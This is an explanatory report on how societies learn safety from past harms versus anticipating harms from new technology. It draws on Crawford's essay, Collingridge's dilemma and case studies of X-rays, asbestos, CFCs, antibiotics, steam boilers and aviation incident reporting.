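# Operational Safety and Development Safety: Learning from Harms That Have Happened and Anticipating Harms from Technology Not Yet Built

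## What operational safety and development safety mean

Operational safety is safety from harms that are already occurring. People improve it through experience, by watching what goes wrong, trying a fix, and measuring whether the harm falls. Most work on car crashes is operational safety. Development safety is safety from technology that nobody has developed yet. There is no experience to learn from, so people try to anticipate the dangers through theory or small early tests. An example is working out, before anyone releases one from a laboratory, how a genetically engineered insect might do damage.

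Both names come from Jason Crawford, founder of The Roots of Progress, an American organisation that writes about technological progress and promotes it. Crawford offered them in a few lines on the Progress Forum, a discussion site, in reply to a reader who wanted a way to classify the harmful side effects of new technologies. The question was up by 2 October 2022, when another user, leo, answered it. Crawford explained that the distinction had been at the back of his mind while he wrote a longer essay, "Towards a philosophy of safety". The essay came out in September 2022, and Crawford reprinted it that month in a newsletter, The Roots of Progress' *What happened to the idea of progress?*

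Neither term is standard, and both have other everyday meanings. Airlines and nuclear plants use "operational safety" for safe day-to-day running, which includes many precautions against accidents that have never happened. "Development safety" sounds like keeping engineers unhurt while they build a prototype. Crawford came close to that sense earlier, in *A conversation about progress and safety*, when he compared the procedures that keep airliners safe with those that keep biology laboratories safe. That comparison sorts safety by where the work happens, while the later terms sort it by whether there is any experience to learn from.

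In this report, a hazard is anything that can cause harm, whether or not it has done so yet. Release means putting a technology into real use, whether by the public or only inside the organisation that made it.

### Why Crawford wants more anticipation

Crawford starts from the idea that safety is one dimension of progress, like speed or cost. Steam engines got pressure valves, and surgeons began using antiseptics. A century ago drug makers sold medicines with little or no testing, but today they run trials in several stages. Most such improvements came only after accidents had killed people and someone had worked out the cause and how to prevent a repeat.

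In the Roots of Progress essay he gives two reasons why that order of events will work less well in future. As ordinary life gets safer, it makes sense to tolerate less risk from anything new. Stronger technology can also do more damage. Nuclear weapons made total war far more dangerous, and engineered pandemics or rogue AI could be worse still. The second reason matters more, because a safer society may want fewer accidents but can still learn from the few it has, unless the worst one is too large to recover from.

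Crawford made this explicit after posting a draft of the essay for comment. A reader recommended Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist who held that safety comes from trial and error. Crawford largely agreed, except about existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival, because a mistake there leaves no way to learn or recover. A critical try is an attempt of this kind, whose failure would prevent any further attempt.

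He also sees signs that people have begun to anticipate more. Genetic engineers paused some experiments until they could agree on precautions at the 1975 Asilomar conference. Companies building self-driving cars test them extensively, much of it in simulation, whereas the first cars went on the road with hardly any safety features.

### The feedback loop and its substitutes

Operational safety is a repeating cycle of use, harm, detection, diagnosis, fix, and measurement. For example, a worker using a factory saw loses a finger, and a supervisor records the injury. Someone examines the saw and finds that the blade is exposed where the hand passes. The factory fits a guard, and the next year's injury count shows whether it helped. That last step is easy to skip, but without an injury count or a visit to the workshop, the factory wouldn't find out if somebody had unscrewed the guard. Crawford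 notes that factory workers often disliked guards and goggles that slowed them down.

A technology's operating record is the accumulated history of its use and failures. It can include near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. People can learn the same lesson from a near miss as from an accident, with less harm. The US Federal Aviation Administration encourages people to report safety incidents anonymously, and it penalises violations more leniently when someone has reported them.

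Without use, every later step needs a substitute. Small trials, simulations and the records of related technologies can stand in for use itself, but small trials miss harms that appear only at scale. leo gave the example of blockchain organisations, many of which are controlled by a handful of people. That hardly matters with fewer than a million users, but it would matter a great deal if trillions of dollars of securities moved onto the same system. Staged release is a compromise that widens access step by step, with monitoring and a way to stop between steps, so that the loop can start while few people are exposed.

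When no harm has yet happened to draw people's attention, someone has to look for possible harms. Kevin Esvelt did this after he thought of building a gene drive with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. A gene drive is a genetic element that passes to more than the usual half of an organism's offspring, so it can spread through a wild population. Esvelt went through the ways someone might misuse one before he told even George Church, the geneticist he mostly worked with. Looking does not always succeed. At first, nobody suspected that X-rays, which people can neither see nor feel, were harmful.

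Development safety replaces diagnosis with a risk model, an explicit account of how harm could arise, often with a probability for each step. An accident investigator works back from a wreck to its cause, so at least one path to harm is certainly real. A modeller works forward from possible causes and may unknowingly leave out the path that matters most.

Fixes come early too, as safeguards in the design or as a decision about what to build first. Crawford favours differential technology development, which means creating protective technologies before the dangerous ones they protect against. For example, rapid vaccine platforms and wastewater monitoring would come before more powerful tools for genetic engineering. He also wants several safeguards, since any one can fail. Extra safeguards help only to the extent that they fail independently. In a common-cause failure, one cause disables several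 safeguards that people had assumed were independent, and before release there is little experience to check that assumption against.

Before a technology is released, there is no good substitute for measuring its harms. Trials can test parts of a risk model, but there is no injury rate to reduce yet. If no harm ever follows, it is hard to tell whether a precaution worked or was unnecessary. Predicted harms also have no victims to move people to act. American workers' compensation laws followed reports by journalists such as Crystal Eastman and William Hard. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin's antibiotic effect, warned early that bacteria could evolve resistance, but doctors still overprescribed antibiotics.

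### Where anticipation becomes prophecy

Crawford writes that people can use theory to identify risks ahead of experience only up to a point. Beyond that, he says, the attempt turns into "prophecy", a word he takes from the philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch.

Popper was arguing about history, not machines, and he rejected the belief that history follows laws that a social scientist could use to predict the future. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he separated conditional predictions (if X happens, Y will follow) from unconditional prophecies (Y will happen). Science mostly produces conditional predictions. Astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally only because they know that the conditions in their laws hold, and because the solar system is "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent". Human society has none of these properties.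 It also changes with what people discover, and nobody can know what a discovery will be before making it.

*Against Bayesianism*, Walker's interview with Deutsch, includes the example of someone forecasting energy production in 1900, who could not have included nuclear power because foreseeing it would have meant already having the knowledge. For Deutsch, a legitimate prediction rests on a good explanation, one that is hard to vary while still explaining what it is supposed to explain. Even then, the prediction remains a conjecture. So astronomers can calculate the chance that a rock from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth in the next thousand years, but they have no basis for calculating the chance for objects from elsewhere in the galaxy. Deutsch objects on the same ground to the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe within a century.

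Development safety is still possible because much of what a safety engineer needs to know is what would happen under particular conditions. For example, physics tells us that a reactor core will overheat if its cooling pumps stop and nothing replaces them. This justifies a backup pump even if no one can predict how many reactors the world will build. Forecasting deaths from nuclear power over the next hundred years is harder because the number depends on designs, laws and public attitudes that do not exist yet.

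One reader of the *Draft for comment* asked Crawford what the limits were and when they were greater or lesser. The published essay kept the passage almost word for word. Popper's conditions suggest that a harm is harder to predict the more it depends on what people will later learn and decide, rather than on a mechanism that someone can already describe.

A decision to go ahead still needs some view of how likely the "if" is. In *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, Clara Collier and Crawford disagree about this for advanced AI. Crawford says his side refuses to give probabilities when there are too many unknown unknowns. Collier replies that most arguments for concern start from systems that exist now and look a few years or decades ahead, so calling the risk fundamentally unknowable is a very strong claim. Collier seems right on that point. Popper argued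 that no one can foretell discoveries, but it doesn't follow that all outcomes are equally hard to foresee. Whether any particular figure deserves trust is a separate question, and Collier concedes that such numbers can create a false sense of rigour.

Crawford relies on general capability to deal with hazards that nobody can foresee. Broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, for instance, would help against a virus that no one has imagined. Deutsch goes further and wants knowledge to grow faster. He told Walker that a little more knowledge would have saved every civilisation that perished, and that creating too much scientific knowledge never destroyed one. This is weak evidence about the future because those civilisations did not have technology powerful enough to destroy them. Crawford's concern is that technology is becoming more powerful.

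### Two questions under one pair of names

Crawford's definitions conflate two questions, whether the technology is in use and whether anyone has seen the harm. The answers are often the same, but they can differ.

| | Someone has already seen this kind of harm | Nobody has yet seen the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Technology in use** | Cars: deaths and injuries in crashes | X-rays when doctors first used them: radiation injury |
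| **Technology not yet in use** | A new drug before release: poisoning of a kind that earlier drugs caused | A CRISPR gene drive when Esvelt first thought of it: deliberate misuse |

Crawford's terms fit car crashes and the gene drive well, but not X-rays. X-rays were already in use, which would seem to make them a matter for operational safety, but learning from the harm could not start until somebody recognised that the rays had caused an injury. Latency, the time between exposure to a hazard and the appearance of recognisable harm, can delay that recognition for years. Rarity can too, as with a tail risk, a harm so rare and so large that an ordinary record of use is unlikely to contain it.

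A harm can also go unrecorded because nothing has broken. Kevin Kelly, who writes the blog The Technium, distinguishes problems caused by a technology working imperfectly from problems caused by it working perfectly. For example, face recognition that never made a mistake would leave people no way to go unnoticed in public, but a log of malfunctions would not include that harm.

Nobody has taken the new drug outside a trial, yet its makers know to look for liver damage because earlier drugs caused it. How useful that knowledge is depends on transfer, which is how far a lesson from one system or setting holds for another.

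Experience with older technologies also weakens Crawford's evidence that people have become more proactive. One commenter on the essay objected that heavy testing before release seems to happen only in classes of technology that have already caused trouble, and gave social media as an example of a product released without much testing. Self-driving cars fit the objection, since their makers had a century of road deaths to learn from. Some of what looks like foresight may therefore come from past harms. The genetic engineers of the 1970s are a better example for Crawford, because they stopped to consider the risks before their technique had hurt anyone.

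A technology can move from one cell of the table to another. X-rays moved from the right-hand column to the left once doctors recognised the injuries they caused. A product can also occupy two cells at once if it has one well-known harm and another that nobody has noticed. In the exchange with Collier, Crawford allows for this by advising AI developers to test models thoroughly before release and keep monitoring them in use.

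## Judging whether a hazard can be learned from after release

The cycle of use, harm, diagnosis and repair works well for a factory saw. When a saw cuts off a finger, the harm is immediate and obvious, the cause is clear, and the factory can fit a guard within days. Many hazards lack at least one of these advantages, so people who wait to learn from them may learn late or never.

There is no standard checklist for judging whether a hazard can be learned from after release, but such learning depends on six conditions. The harm must be survivable, visible, attributable to its cause, quick to appear compared with the technology's spread, correctable once found, and informative about the next version. It is best to check each harm separately, because a technology can meet these conditions for one harm but not for another. X-rays burned people's skin within a year of their discovery, but the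 cancers they caused took much longer to appear.

### Survivable: could anyone try again?

A harm is survivable in this sense if people could still study it and try again afterwards, even if it caused deaths. For example, Thomas Edison's assistant Clarence Dally died of X-ray injuries in 1904, and others learned from his death. The test is whether the people and institutions needed for a second attempt would still exist after the worst plausible outcome, not the typical one.

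*Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes the cases that fail this test. It sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. An existential risk is one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically limit its potential. Bostrom argues, as Crawford later did, that trial and error cannot work here. People have to foresee the threat and pay for prevention before anything has gone wrong. He adds that our instincts and institutions for handling danger developed through repeated disasters, such as epidemics and wars, so our fear may be badly matched to a disaster that has never happened.

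Bostrom's first example of a man-made existential risk is the first atomic explosion, in 1945. Some people at the time worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, and any checking had to be done before the detonation. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the explosion as an existential risk because people have to decide based on what they know at the time.

The core of this claim is hard to dispute, but it is about outcomes, and a single technology can have many. Bostrom says that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would not be existential, though an all-out war between the superpowers might have been. A technology may therefore have smaller failures that people can study as well as a large one that they can't. How much people can learn about the large one from the smaller ones is a separate question, and for AI the answer is disputed.

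The absence of harm is also weak evidence that a risk was assessed well. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, looks at early genetic engineering and at particle colliders, which a few experts thought might destroy the Earth. The research went ahead and no catastrophe followed. The article allows that the risk assessments may have been sound, but also that they may have been close to a ritual and everyone was lucky.

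Survivability is the only one of the six conditions whose failure is final. Better monitoring or a slower release can partly make up for a failure of the other five.

### Visible: who would notice?

Checking visibility means finding out which record would contain the harm, who keeps it, and whether the injured people would still be in it. Asbestos illustrates why the last check matters.

Companies began mining asbestos, a fireproof mineral, at Thetford in Canada in 1879. *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg's chapter in the European Environment Agency's collection of hazard case studies, *Late lessons from early warnings*, describes the early reports of harm. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that the dust was injuring workers. She saw that every unhealthy trade has some old workers who seem to thrive, and that only reliable death statistics could show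 what had happened to the rest. A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker who said he was the only survivor of the ten people in his workroom. Murray told a government inquiry about the man in 1906, but nobody checked the story, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease.

Officials did not survey asbestos workers' health until a study published in 1930. It found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66% of those who had worked with asbestos for 20 years or more. This figure was probably too low, because the study left out former workers, including those who had quit through illness. When Gee visited asbestos plants in the 1980s as a union safety adviser, workers still pointed to the healthy old men at the annual pensioners' party, a group that excluded workers who had died.

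The harm from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), synthetic gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, was even harder to detect from experience. A refrigerator could run perfectly and its gas could still later damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation, so customer complaints would not have revealed the problem. Two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, worked out in theory that CFCs break up high in the atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Rowland (1995), in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, recalls that he had sent a colleague a preprint by April 1974. The case against CFCs then rested largely on chemistry until 1985, when scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

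### Attributable: what else could have caused it?

A harm is easier to trace to a technology if it has few other causes. Evaluators can check this by finding out how common the injury is among people who never used the technology, and what other explanations a doctor or investigator would consider first.

Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, and according to Malone, researchers published more than 1,100 papers on them the following year. Lambert, in *Radiation*, another chapter of the European collection, records that Edison and others reported eye and skin damage in 1896. Crawford's remark that no one guessed at first is therefore true only of the first months. Many doctors nevertheless blamed the injuries on static electricity or unusual sensitivity in patients, and some denied any effect. The physicist Elihu Thomson held his little finger in the beam over several days, damaged it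 severely, and warned others. But no society published protection rules until German radiologists did in 1913.

Women who painted luminous dials shaped their brushes to a point with their lips and swallowed radium as they worked. In 1924 a New York dentist described a disease of the jaw in some of them and blamed phosphorus. A pathologist, Harrison Martland, recognised radium as the cause and began a study the next year.

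Asbestos causes both a rare cancer and a common one, and researchers linked the rare one to asbestos much faster. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, is very rare in people who have not been exposed to asbestos. Two doctors in South Africa investigated 47 cases and found past exposure in all but two. They published their findings in 1960, and by 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos was the cause.

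Lung cancer took longer because smoking causes it too. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that asbestos workers with at least 20 years' exposure had ten times the normal risk. The British government took another 30 years to accept asbestos lung cancer as a disease eligible for compensation, and then only in people who also had asbestosis. A later study, which Gee and Greenberg cite, found that asbestos multiplied the risk by 5, smoking by 10, and the two together by more than 50. Because the risks multiply, asking which of the two caused a particular smoker's cancer makes little sense.

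A cause can also be hard to find because it is far from the damage. In *Polar Ozone Depletion (Nobel Lecture)*, Molina points out that the Antarctic ozone hole came mostly from emissions in the Northern Hemisphere. An investigator who searched only near the hole would have found almost no emissions that could explain it.

### Quick: does the warning arrive before most of the exposure?

Whether a hazard can be learned from after release depends on how long the harm takes to appear compared with how fast the technology is spreading. A delay of three years may be tolerable for a machine that a few factories buy each year, but not for one whose use doubles every few months.

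Suppose the number of people who have ever used a product doubles every 6 months and its harm takes 3 years to detect. There are six doublings in 3 years, so exposure grows 64-fold before the first warning. The general formula is

growth before the warning = 2^(time to detect ÷ doubling time)

If 1,000 people had used the product at the start, 64,000 have used it by the time of the warning. Suppose that a single use is enough to harm one person in a hundred, and that the injury appears exactly 3 years later. By the day of the warning, doctors will have seen 10 cases, all among the first 1,000 users. But 640 people in total will eventually fall ill, even if sales stop that day.

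In the meantime, the record also understates the risk. Dividing 10 cases by 64,000 users gives a risk of 1 in 6,400, when the true figure is 1 in 100. The estimate is too low because 63 out of every 64 users have not yet had time to fall ill. Rare harms are even harder to detect, since many people may have to use a product before a single case occurs.

In this example, detecting the harm in 18 months would cut the growth from 64-fold to 8-fold. Slowing the spread so that use doubled only once a year would have about the same effect. If use kept doubling at the original rate, another year of debate over what to do would raise the growth from 64-fold to 256-fold. No product can keep doubling for long, so this calculation best fits the early years of a technology.

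Asbestos spread far more slowly than this, but the diseases it causes take decades to appear. Lung cancer appears 20 to 25 years after exposure begins, and mesothelioma after about 40. In Britain, mesothelioma deaths are estimated to peak about 50 to 60 years after asbestos imports peaked. Around 1999 the epidemiologist Julian Peto estimated that 250,000 people in the European Union would get mesothelioma over the following 35 years. Most of the exposure behind these cases had already happened, so no new rule could prevent it.

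A harm that shows quickly can also distract people from a slow one. In 1925 the physicist Arthur Mutscheller proposed limiting X-ray workers' monthly dose to one hundredth of the dose that reddens skin. This was a sensible precaution against burns, but it allowed very roughly 700 millisieverts a year, compared with today's limit of 20 for workers. Lambert found no sign that the people setting limits in the 1920s expected cancer to follow after a long delay. By 1934, more than 200 radiologists had reportedly died of cancers that doctors attributed to radiation.

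Users who carry a risk during this waiting period are, in effect, taking part in an experiment. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, van de Poel (2015) treats the introduction of a new technology as a literal experiment. He argues that prediction cannot cope with the unknowns in social change, and that people should judge the introduction by the principles for research on human subjects, including respect for autonomy. That seems fair for a drug, whose users can at least read a warning, but it is harder to apply to asbestos, which also gave mesothelioma to people who only lived near a factory.

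### Correctable: Collingridge's dilemma

Finding a harm helps little if nobody can then do much about it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, made this the subject of *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). His dilemma is that early on, when a technology is easy to change, people don't know enough about its harmful social consequences to justify controlling it. By the time they do, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

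A harmful technology gets harder to control as other technologies, investments and jobs come to depend on it, which Collingridge calls entrenchment. Asbestos went into buildings, boilers and brakes, and its makers' profits and their workers' wages relied on it. Britain introduced the world's first asbestos dust regulations in 1931, but there were only two prosecutions under them by 1968. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993 and expected 52,600 victims between 1969 and 2030. By one Dutch estimate, a ban in 1965, soon after experts had accepted the link with mesothelioma, would have spared about 34,000 people.

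Collingridge still saw some hope of control, and he wanted people to choose technologies that they could correct cheaply and quickly if the choice proved mistaken. That favours low fixed costs, several competing options, and many small units over a few huge ones, even if this loses some economies of scale. His work suggests asking, before release, who could order a stop, how long it would take, what it would cost, and what people would use instead. It also helps to ask whether the harm would end when the use ended.

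The main later criticism of the dilemma is that it overstates both how hard harms are to foresee early and how hard a technology is to control late. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that a new technology often causes harm in a familiar way. A new kind of factory may still emit smoke that chemists have understood for decades, so regulators need not wait for victims. Late control also works more often than Collingridge's account suggests. For example, countries cleaned up car emissions after millions of dirty cars were already on the road. The article finds that a newly discovered mechanism of harm, as with CFCs, predicts trouble better than a new technology does. It adds that late control counts as success only if nothing collapses irreversibly in the meantime.

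Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, add that Collingridge is vague about what "early" and "late" mean, so the dilemma is more useful as a warning to watch for the point when control starts to slip than as a law that it always will. *An absurdist ethics of AI* draws on the philosophers Kudina and Verbeek to raise a possible further difficulty. By the time people know a technology's social effects, living with it may have changed the values by which they judge those effects.

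CFCs show that late control can work. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty limiting them, in 1987. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (2021) calls this response "immediate", although it came 13 years after the warning. It was fast compared with the response to asbestos, which Britain took a century to ban after Deane's report. CHE (2013), an environmental health network, cites a United Nations estimate that action from 1987 avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataract. Joe Farman, one of the discoverers of the ozone hole, wrote in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone* that an end had come into sight "by good fortune rather than good judgement". Recovery was also slow, and in the mid-1990s scientists expected the hole to last almost another 50 years.

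Antibiotic resistance fails this condition more badly. In his Nobel lecture in December 1945, Alexander Fleming explained that bacteria in the laboratory easily became resistant to penicillin if the dose was too small to kill them. He imagined a man who buys penicillin for a sore throat, takes too little, and infects his wife with resistant bacteria, so that her treatment fails and she dies. The mechanism was known, and the advice was simple but easy to ignore. Each prescription offered the patient a possible immediate benefit, while the harm came later and mostly to other people.

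Nobody can recall resistant bacteria that have spread from one patient to another the way a company can recall a faulty car. Doctors also cannot stop using antibiotics, because people with serious infections need them. The European Environment Agency's *Conclusions* to its case studies report that some costly harms could not have been foreseen, but that in many other cases people clearly ignored early warnings, and even "loud and late" ones.

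### Informative: does the lesson fit the next version?

Engineers usually build more than one version of a product, so a lesson from the old version is most useful if it also applies to the new one. They can check this by listing what has changed and asking whether the harm depends on any of it.

Asbestos factories failed to meet this condition partly because they improved. Murray told the 1906 inquiry that employers were now taking trouble to keep dust down, so disease was less likely than before. At a conference in New York in 1964, a study of workers at a regulated English factory was used to argue that the hazard might be gone. In both cases conditions really had changed, and few people had worked under the new ones for the 20 to 25 years that lung cancer takes to develop. By the time the evidence came in, conditions had changed again, and someone could make the same argument about the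 newer ones. Gee and Greenberg call this gap the "latency lacuna". They recommend assuming that present exposure to a carcinogen is unsafe until there is good evidence otherwise, and they think this is worth doing even though it could mean restricting some harmless substances.

Knowing how asbestos causes disease proved more useful for predicting other hazards than counting its victims. Asbestos is dangerous because people can inhale its long, thin fibres, which last in the body. In 1979 Britain's Health and Safety Executive predicted that substitutes with the same physical form would probably cause cancer too, and the International Agency for Research on Cancer later confirmed this for some synthetic fibres. Manufacturers can make mineral wool and glass fibre with thicker or less durable fibres, which appear to be much less hazardous.

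People can also learn to protect one group from a hazard and fail to protect another. Most early X-ray precautions protected the radiologist. William Rollins, a Boston dentist, warned in the early 1900s about X-raying pregnant women, but few doctors listened. In 1958 Alice Stewart and colleagues linked the practice to leukaemia in children, and other doctors did not believe them at first. Doll later estimated that the practice had caused about 5% of childhood cancers, or some 75 cases a year in Britain and 300 in the United States.

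### Five technologies compared

The table scores one harm from each technology by what people could have learned from ordinary use as it spread. Civil aviation is there for contrast. A crash is obvious and immediate, investigators can usually examine the wreck, and a small number of airlines and manufacturers can apply a fix to many similar aircraft. Aviation gets only "partly" in the last column because a major redesign can introduce new ways of failing.

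Antibiotic resistance is fairly visible because treatments fail and laboratories can test the bacteria, but a resistant infection can seldom be traced to a particular careless prescription. CFCs score well in the last column because the same chemistry applies to other gases that carry chlorine or bromine into the upper atmosphere.

| Technology and harm | Survivable | Visible | Attributable | Quick | Correctable | Informative |
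|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early X-rays: cancer | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| Asbestos: cancer | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| CFCs: ozone loss | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Antibiotics: resistance | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Civil aviation: crashes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

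## Turning accidents into fixes

Even when a hazard meets all six conditions, an accident leads to greater safety only if people report it, preserve the evidence, investigate, and find out what contributed to it. They must then choose a fix, spread it to everyone who faces the same hazard, and check that it worked. This process took most of a century for steam boilers.

### Steam boilers

James Watt's steam engines ran at low pressure, between 5 and 15 pounds per square inch. He opposed higher pressures because he expected them to cause explosions. After his patent expired in 1800, other engineers built high-pressure engines, and boilers began to explode, especially on American steamboats. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848. Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, describes this history in "High-Pressure Steam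 Engines and Computer Software" (1992), which IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* reprinted in 2021.

Engineers soon fitted two safety devices, a valve that let out steam when the pressure got too high and a lead plug that melted if the boiler overheated. But the number of explosions kept rising. According to Leveson, this was because engineers did not understand what went on inside a boiler and had assumed that careful, competent people would run it. In fact, operators had little training and could get more work done by overriding the safety devices. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* describes operators putting bricks on safety valves to raise the pressure, and a 12-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers underneath four storeys of workers.

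In 1830 an explosion on the steamboat *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people near Memphis. The federal government then paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, to find out why boilers burst. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) describe the experiments, which included blowing up boilers in a quarry, in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*. The Institute's team showed that water in a hot boiler did not split into hydrogen and oxygen, although many people had blamed boiler explosions on hydrogen formed this way. The team also found that pumping water into an overheated boiler lowered the pressure, whereas others had thought the water flashed into steam and burst the boiler.

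In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people, and Congress passed its first safety law that July. The *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* required owners to have their boilers inspected every six months. The inspector judged whether a boiler was "sound and fit for use", but the act did not specify any test. His only pay for the job was $5 from the owner for each inspection. According to Langlois and colleagues, many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent, and even a thorough visual inspection was almost useless without a pressure test.

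Congress relied on punishment for the rest. A crew member whose negligence killed someone could get ten years' hard labour, and if a boiler burst, a court would presume negligence unless the owner proved otherwise. But few people sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages.

The law also dealt with the wrong danger. Boilers mostly exploded at or near docks. The pump that fed the boiler ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped when the boat stopped, while the fire kept burning. As the water level fell, the fire overheated the exposed metal and weakened it. Congress told captains to open the safety valve at every stop, which kept the pressure down but did not replace any water and, if anything, would have used it up faster.

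By 1852 people knew more about steamboat explosions. The Franklin Institute had printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and few people on the rivers had heard of it. In 1849, however, the Commissioner of Patents printed 10,000 copies of a new study that included long extracts from it. Accidents also kept up pressure for a better law. According to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*, seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before Congress acted.

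This time the U.S. Congress told inspectors of passenger steamers what to test. They had to pump each high-pressure boiler full of cold water at one and a half times its working pressure, so that a weak boiler would leak or crack without a steam explosion. They also had to check that the boiler would get enough water "whether such vessel is in motion or not". Engineers needed a licence and could lose it if they failed to report a dangerous accident. Nine supervising inspectors, on government salaries, met at least once a year to agree on rules.

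People disagreed at first about whether the new law worked. *Steamboat Accidents*, published in Scientific American a few months after the law took effect, complained of a great number of accidents since. A correspondent in the same magazine's *The New Steamboat Law* compared seven months under the law with the same months of 1852 and declared it a success. But 1852 had been an exceptionally bad year, so the next year would probably have been better even without the law.

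Langlois and colleagues made a fairer comparison by dividing the number of explosions on the western rivers by the distance people travelled. The rate had already fallen about 14-fold between 1825 and 1851, as builders and crews improved. If that trend had continued, there would have been 0.0095 explosions per million person-miles in 1853, but the actual rate was 0.0022. By 1860 the gap was smaller, with a projected rate of 0.0037 and an actual rate of 0.0022. They found no effect from the 1838 law. The estimate for the 1852 law rests on only eight years of data, and a pump that kept working at the dock had spread shortly before, which may explain part of the drop. Legislation probably deserves much of the credit for the sudden drop after 1852, but little for the long decline before it.

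Congress left out locomotives and factory boilers. In 1905 boiler explosions killed 383 people in the United States and 14 in Britain, which had enforced high standards in the late 1800s. That March an old backup boiler exploded in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and 58 people died. Massachusetts published boiler rules in 1908, according to *Engineering History* by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). The society followed in 1915 with its own code, which ASME says was 114 pages long, and most states later made it law.

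### Reporting and preserving evidence

People can only investigate events they hear about. Until the 1880s, Britain's only official inquiry into a factory boiler explosion was a coroner's inquest, which was held only if someone had died. If a boiler blew up at night in an empty building, nobody had to find out why, even though the same fault might kill someone at another factory.

Lessons from near misses are even easier to lose. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly cleared the ground. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not get the warning.

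The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a confidential reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares what it learns. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

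An organisation that has serious accidents but hears of few near misses probably has a reporting problem. A fall in reports may mean that people are making fewer mistakes or that they have become afraid to admit them. Airlines can check which by comparing pilots' reports with data from flight recorders, which pick up a bad landing whether or not anyone reports it.

Evidence disappears quickly. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland. The cockpit voice recorder held only two hours of audio, and nobody switched it off in time after the landing, so it recorded over the event. Investigators found that the bolts meant to hold the panel were missing. Workers had removed the panel in Boeing's factory, but Boeing could not produce any record of the job. It is better to discover missing records before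 an accident, for example by picking a machine at random and asking for its last month of maintenance records.

### Investigating without stopping at blame

Britain's boiler inquests usually ended in a verdict of accidental death. Bartrip quotes the engineer William Fairbairn, who complained that the jurors did not understand boilers and that most witnesses knew even less. Fairbairn said people often took the verdict "as a licence for a repetition of neglect". In 1870, the coroner at Barnstaple asked the government to pay for an expert witness, but the Home Office refused.

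Aviation uses specialist investigators, who in the United States work for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB is independent of the FAA, which matters because the FAA approves aircraft designs and may itself have contributed to an accident. Under international rules, accident investigations are meant to prevent another accident, not to assign blame. However, the NTSB can only recommend changes, and the FAA may decline to make them.

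Even expert investigators can be too quick to blame the last person who touched the controls. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, people blamed the operators. Leveson points out that equipment failures started the accident, and that the computer was printing alarms hours late while the operators had to decide what to do within minutes. Most of the operators' major errors became apparent only afterwards.

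Because of hindsight bias, someone who already knows how an accident ended can easily pick out the one alarm that mattered, but the operator had to find it among many others. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) repeats Leveson's advice to treat operator error as a product of the environment and change that environment. After a Tesla driver using Autopilot died in a crash in Florida in 2016, the NTSB acknowledged human error but also found a problem the manufacturer could fix: the car's design had let him stop paying attention for long periods.

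If an investigation ends with "human error" and recommends only retraining or dismissal, it has probably stopped too soon. Investigators can check by asking whether another competent person, with the same information and the same pressure to get the job done, would have acted the same way. Punishment is still appropriate when people break rules on purpose. The 1852 steamboat law allowed up to 18 months in prison for deliberately blocking a safety valve, and pilots get no immunity for intentional violations.

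### Choosing, spreading and checking a fix

Leveson distinguishes removing a hazard from controlling it. A builder worried about fire can use materials that do not burn, or install smoke detectors and sprinklers, which help only if they work when a fire starts. Removing the hazard is usually safer, but it may cost more or be impossible.

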